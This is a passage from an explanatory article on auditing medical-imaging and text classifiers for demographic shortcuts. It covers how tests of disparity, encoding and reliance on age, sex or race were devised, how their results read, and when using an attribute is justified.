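3. Change the encoding. Add a second output that predicts age, and retrain. The shared layers follow the gradient ∇L(disease) + λ∇L(age), where each L is a prediction error. A positive λ makes them keep more information about age, and a negative λ makes them discard it.
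4. Repeat this with 25 values of λ and five random starting points, which gives 125 models. Leave out those that detect the disease poorly.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and s. A significant negative correlation means that models which encode age more strongly are less fair, which is the sign of a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues checked the test on three versions of the training data, with 125 models for each. For the biased version, they preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they removed patients until the two groups had similar ages.

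| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116, not significant |

The test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one after the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease, and none after they removed it. In the biased data, discarding age information roughly halved the unfairness and only slightly reduced performance.

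The same experiment shows that we can learn little from the amount of encoding alone. Brown and colleagues compared models from the balanced and biased data that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of age in the balanced set and by 47 percent in the biased set. These percentages come from the formula e^(10s) − 1, which strictly describes a change in odds. For instance, a 47 percent rise in the odds of detection would raise a detection rate of 70 percent to about 77 percent.

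The results for other conditions varied. Among models that detect enlarged hearts, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, and some of the fairer models detected the condition just as well. But for the label "abnormal" in the original X-ray data, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model made too little use of age for this label. A developer who removed age information by default could make that model less fair.

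### The acne model

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to a skin disease model, looking at acne, the most common condition in the data. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older people. Its unfairness reached s = 0.0755, about twice the average for the biased X-ray models in the comparison above. The paper reports this as a difference of up to 53 percent per decade, measured as a decrease from the better-served group. Measured the same way, the 47 percent for effusion would be 32 percent.

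Yet changing the strength of the age encoding did not systematically change the unfairness. The correlation was −0.177 and not statistically significant (p = 0.075). This is evidence against the explanation that the model missed acne in older patients because it had learned to associate acne with youth.

But the evidence is not strong. The correlation of −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data is only slightly larger, and each figure comes from at most 125 models, so the difference could easily be chance. Many of the skin models also encoded age about equally strongly despite their different values of λ, which makes a link harder to detect. The test also does not measure reliance directly, since the correlation would be zero if every version of the model used age to the same extent.

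The result also does not show what causes the disparity. Brown and colleagues list several possible causes of such disparities. A condition may look different in different groups, and the training data may include too few examples of one form. The diagnoses used as correct answers may be less reliable for some patients, or their images may be of lower quality. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and removing age information from the model would address none of them.

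### What encoding can and cannot indicate

Some chest X-ray models encode sex almost perfectly. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of three chest X-ray models with an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

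Being able to predict race from a disease model's internal layers proves little about whether the model uses race in its diagnoses. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes an experiment in which Glocker and colleagues trained a new output on a disease model's internal layers to predict race. They did the same with a network trained on ordinary photographs and a disease model trained on scans of only one racial group. Race was about equally easy to predict from all three. The last model cannot have learned to use racial differences in its diagnoses, because its training data contained none.

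Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models and compared how strongly each encoded an attribute with the gap in its error rates. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". These models were all trained on the same hospital's data, whereas Brown and colleagues compared models trained on different data when they found the large difference at equal encoding. So encoding can help rank models by fairness if they were trained on the same data for the same task, but a single model's encoding is weak evidence of whether it is fair.

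Such a ranking can help in choosing a model. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a model that would be fair at hospitals it had not learned from. Choosing the one that encoded the attribute least worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues against requiring models to discard group membership, because this is likely to harm their performance without guaranteeing equal treatment. It adds that a model which encodes demographics can discriminate, which is a reason to compare its results across groups.

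### When equal groups hide a penalty

A classifier can also treat men and women equally on average while disadvantaging women who fit a stereotype. Cheng and Mackey (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, found this in classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. They removed names and pronouns before training, and adjusted the classifiers in various ways to reduce the gap between women and men.

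They measured the remaining bias in three steps:

1. Train a second model, G, to predict whether a biography originally used "she" or "he". Its score shows how typically feminine the text is. The researchers weighted the data so that G could not simply learn which occupations employ more women.
2. For each occupation c, take only the women who work in it and compute r_c, the rank correlation between G's score and the classifier's score for the correct occupation. If r_c is negative, the classifier recognises women with less feminine biographies more readily.
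3. Compute the rank correlation between r_c and p_c, the share of women in the occupation, across all 28 occupations. A high value means that women in male-dominated occupations do better the less feminine their biographies are, while those in female-dominated occupations do better the more feminine theirs are.

The table gives some of the results. The gap is the root mean square difference between women's and men's true positive rates across occupations. Word embeddings represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, while BERT, an older language model, also takes the surrounding sentence into account.

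| Classifier and adjustment | Gap between women and men | Norm bias | Norm bias, task-irrelevant words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Separate thresholds eliminated the gap but left the norm bias unchanged. Suppose the hospital's tagger recognises 80 percent of male doctors but only 60 percent of female ones, and the developer lowers the threshold for women until the tagger recognises 80 percent of them too. The order of the women's scores stays the same, so if the tagger gave its lowest scores to women with long hair and warm smiles, they will make up most of the 20 percent it still misses.

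The last column shows a check on whether the apparent bias is real. "Computer" is a slightly masculine word in these biographies, but it is also good evidence that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and Mackey therefore repeated the measurement with a version of G that used only words unrelated to the occupation. The correlation remained substantial for word embeddings with separate thresholds but disappeared for BERT, so BERT's apparent preference for certain kinds of women may have been a legitimate use of what they wrote about their work.

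The measure compares rankings, so a value of 0.85 shows that the pattern is consistent across occupations, but not how many women the classifier misses because of it. The measure is also based on different people's biographies, so it can't establish that the classifier relies on feminine style. For that, an auditor would have to rewrite the same biography in a more and a less feminine style and compare the scores.

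### What each combination of findings supports

These cases show why an auditor should report disparity, encoding and reliance separately. Each "no" in this table means a reasonably sensitive test found nothing.

| Disparity | Encoding | Reliance | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | There is no sign of stereotyping on the slices and cues tested. |
| No | Yes | No | The model could use the attribute, but there is no sign that it does. |
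| Yes | No | No | Something else causes the gap, such as coats, picture quality or wrong labels. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same, and the encoding does not explain the gap. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The attribute affects individual outputs, but the effects cancel out or another difference offsets them. Smaller groups need checking. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The attribute affects outputs and may contribute to the gap. Whether this is a stereotype depends on whether the task warrants it. |
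| Either | No | Yes | The results conflict. Either the search for encoding missed something, or the test of reliance changed more than the attribute. |

The acne model probably belongs in the fourth row, although shortcut testing gives only indirect evidence about reliance. The biased effusion models belong in the sixth. The occupation classifiers with separate thresholds seem to belong in the fifth, with femininity of style as the attribute, but nobody has yet tested this by changing the style of a biography.

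To fill in the third column, an auditor can use edited pictures or steering. Matched slices give weaker evidence.

### Testing without retraining the model

Shortcut testing requires the training data, the developer's training procedure and enough computing power to train the model 125 times. A developer can arrange this, but an outside auditor usually can't. An auditor who trained a similar family of models on public data would learn only about those models, not the product.

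Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, published a method in December 2025 that leaves the audited model unchanged. It works like this:

1. Train two comparison networks on data in which the label is about equally common among men and women. One predicts the label and the other predicts sex.
2. For each of the three networks, make a map of the important regions in every test picture, much like a saliency map. Divide the maps into blocks, rank the blocks by importance, and take each block's median rank over all the pictures.
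3. Use regression to remove from the audited network's ranking, and from the sex predictor's, whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain. Then correlate what remains of the two.

A high correlation means that the audited network relies on the same image regions as the sex predictor, more than the task itself explains. Achara and colleagues tested this on networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, using 10,000 pictures, only 50 of which broke the link between blondness and gender. The correlation was 0.96 for one type of network. It was 0.91 for effusion in chest X-rays, where the link to sex was equally strong. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

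How strongly the networks encoded gender hardly changed over the same range. A simple classifier could predict gender from the biased CelebA network with an AUC of 0.982 and from the balanced one with an AUC of 0.972, although the biased network's worst-group accuracy was far lower.

The auditor still needs white-box access for most kinds of map, and suitable labelled data for the two comparison networks. The pictures also have to be aligned so that the same block shows the same part of the body in each one. Chest X-rays and cropped faces are aligned this way, but photographs of hospital staff in corridors are not. As with any saliency map, two networks may use the same region but respond to different properties of it.

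Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, addresses a different ambiguity. If removing age from a model's features makes its diagnoses worse, the model may have been using age to guess who is ill. Or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing one also removes some of the other. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both alter the optic disc. Sharma's test covers foundation models, large networks that turn an image into features on which a simple classifier can learn many tasks:

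1. Remove the directions for age and sex from the features, retrain only the simple classifier, and record how far its AUC falls.
2. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, and repeat the first step on these pairs.
3. Subtract the average fall that comes from removing directions based on randomly shuffled ages and sexes, and average the result over 20 different pairings.

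Age and sex no longer predict who is ill among the matched patients, so a loss should disappear if it came from guessing by age and remain if it came from overlapping signs. Sharma tried 12 combinations of model and disease. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all of them, by up to 0.09, but after matching no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. If he had matched on age alone, the losses in four combinations would have seemed to come from overlapping signs, because the models were also using sex.

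Sharma calls all 12 cases shortcuts, but some of them may be justified. A model that correctly gave the 75-year-old in the earlier example a higher probability would also lose accuracy without age, and matching would also remove that loss. In one of the glaucoma datasets, the healthy people were younger than the patients because of how the dataset was put together, so a model that learned this age gap would overestimate the risk for older people elsewhere. In a dataset that reflected the real frequency of glaucoma at each age, the same test result could reflect a justified use of age.

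The paper also describes a check for auditors who can see only a model's scores. They can correlate the scores with age among people without the disease. On the glaucoma dataset with the younger controls, this correlation was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the three models. After partial retraining on that dataset, one model's correlation rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while its AUC stayed about the same. An auditor who cleared the original model would therefore have to test the retrained one too. The check has the same ambiguity as the main test, because a model that rightly uses age will also give healthy older people somewhat higher scores.

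### Deciding whether the use is warranted

Testing the model alone cannot show that its use of age or sex is justified. When an attribute helps cause a disease, Yang and colleagues recommend that the model's reliance on that attribute match its true causal effect. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence, such as how common the disease is at each age among the patients the model will be used on.

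An auditor can check the size of the effect by testing calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, when it predicts a 30 percent chance of disease for members of that group, about 30 percent of them have it. The model that learned from too many young controls would fail this check for 75-year-olds. But an auditor may not be able to require both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups. For the label "no finding", Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

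Using an attribute may be justified in one place and wrong in another. Yang and colleagues point out that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through people's economic circumstances, and that this can vary by region and over time. They say the people who deploy the model should decide whether it may use an attribute as a proxy for such causes.

The law also treats attributes differently. According to *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), the main US law on age discrimination in employment covers people over 40 and permits some actions that would be unlawful for other traits. If a model is equally accurate on average with and without a variable that correlates with sex, the version without it is the less discriminatory alternative, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025).

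Treating every difference as a fault causes errors of its own. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for treating two groups differently. One asked which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the right answer is the cap. They defined two scores:

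difference awareness = A/(A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A/(A + D)

Here A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguished between the groups, B and C count its wrong answers where it should have distinguished, and D counts the times it distinguished where it should not have. Two models from 2024 that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these tests. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was.

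*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half of these questions, because a wrong answer to one may only mean that the model doesn't know the facts. The remaining questions depend on values, so people can dispute which answers are correct.

An auditor can make stereotyped behaviour harder to excuse by deciding which uses of age or sex are justified before seeing any results. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, where they trained a language model to give equally good answers whatever a user's race or gender. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the difference between the prompts should affect a correct answer, following a policy developed with domain experts. They then trained the model for consistency only on the pairs where the difference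 should not matter.

This decision is difficult for the hospital's tagger because sex does carry some information about people's jobs. In the test set, 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women are doctors, and the rest are nurses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same proportions of doctors appear in pictures that show no other evidence. A tagger that labels every man "doctor" and every woman "nurse" gets 120 of the 200 right, while one that gives everybody the same label gets 100 right. The first tagger gets 20 more labels right, but it labels all 40 female doctors as nurses and all 40 male nurses as doctors.

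Using age in a diagnosis can be justified because age reflects a real difference in risk and can lead to better care for the patient. The tagger's use of sex only repeats the hospital's past staffing pattern, and its mistakes affect the people who do not fit that pattern. The hospital also has better evidence in its staff records, and it could let the tagger answer "cannot tell" when a picture shows no badge or other sign of the person's job.
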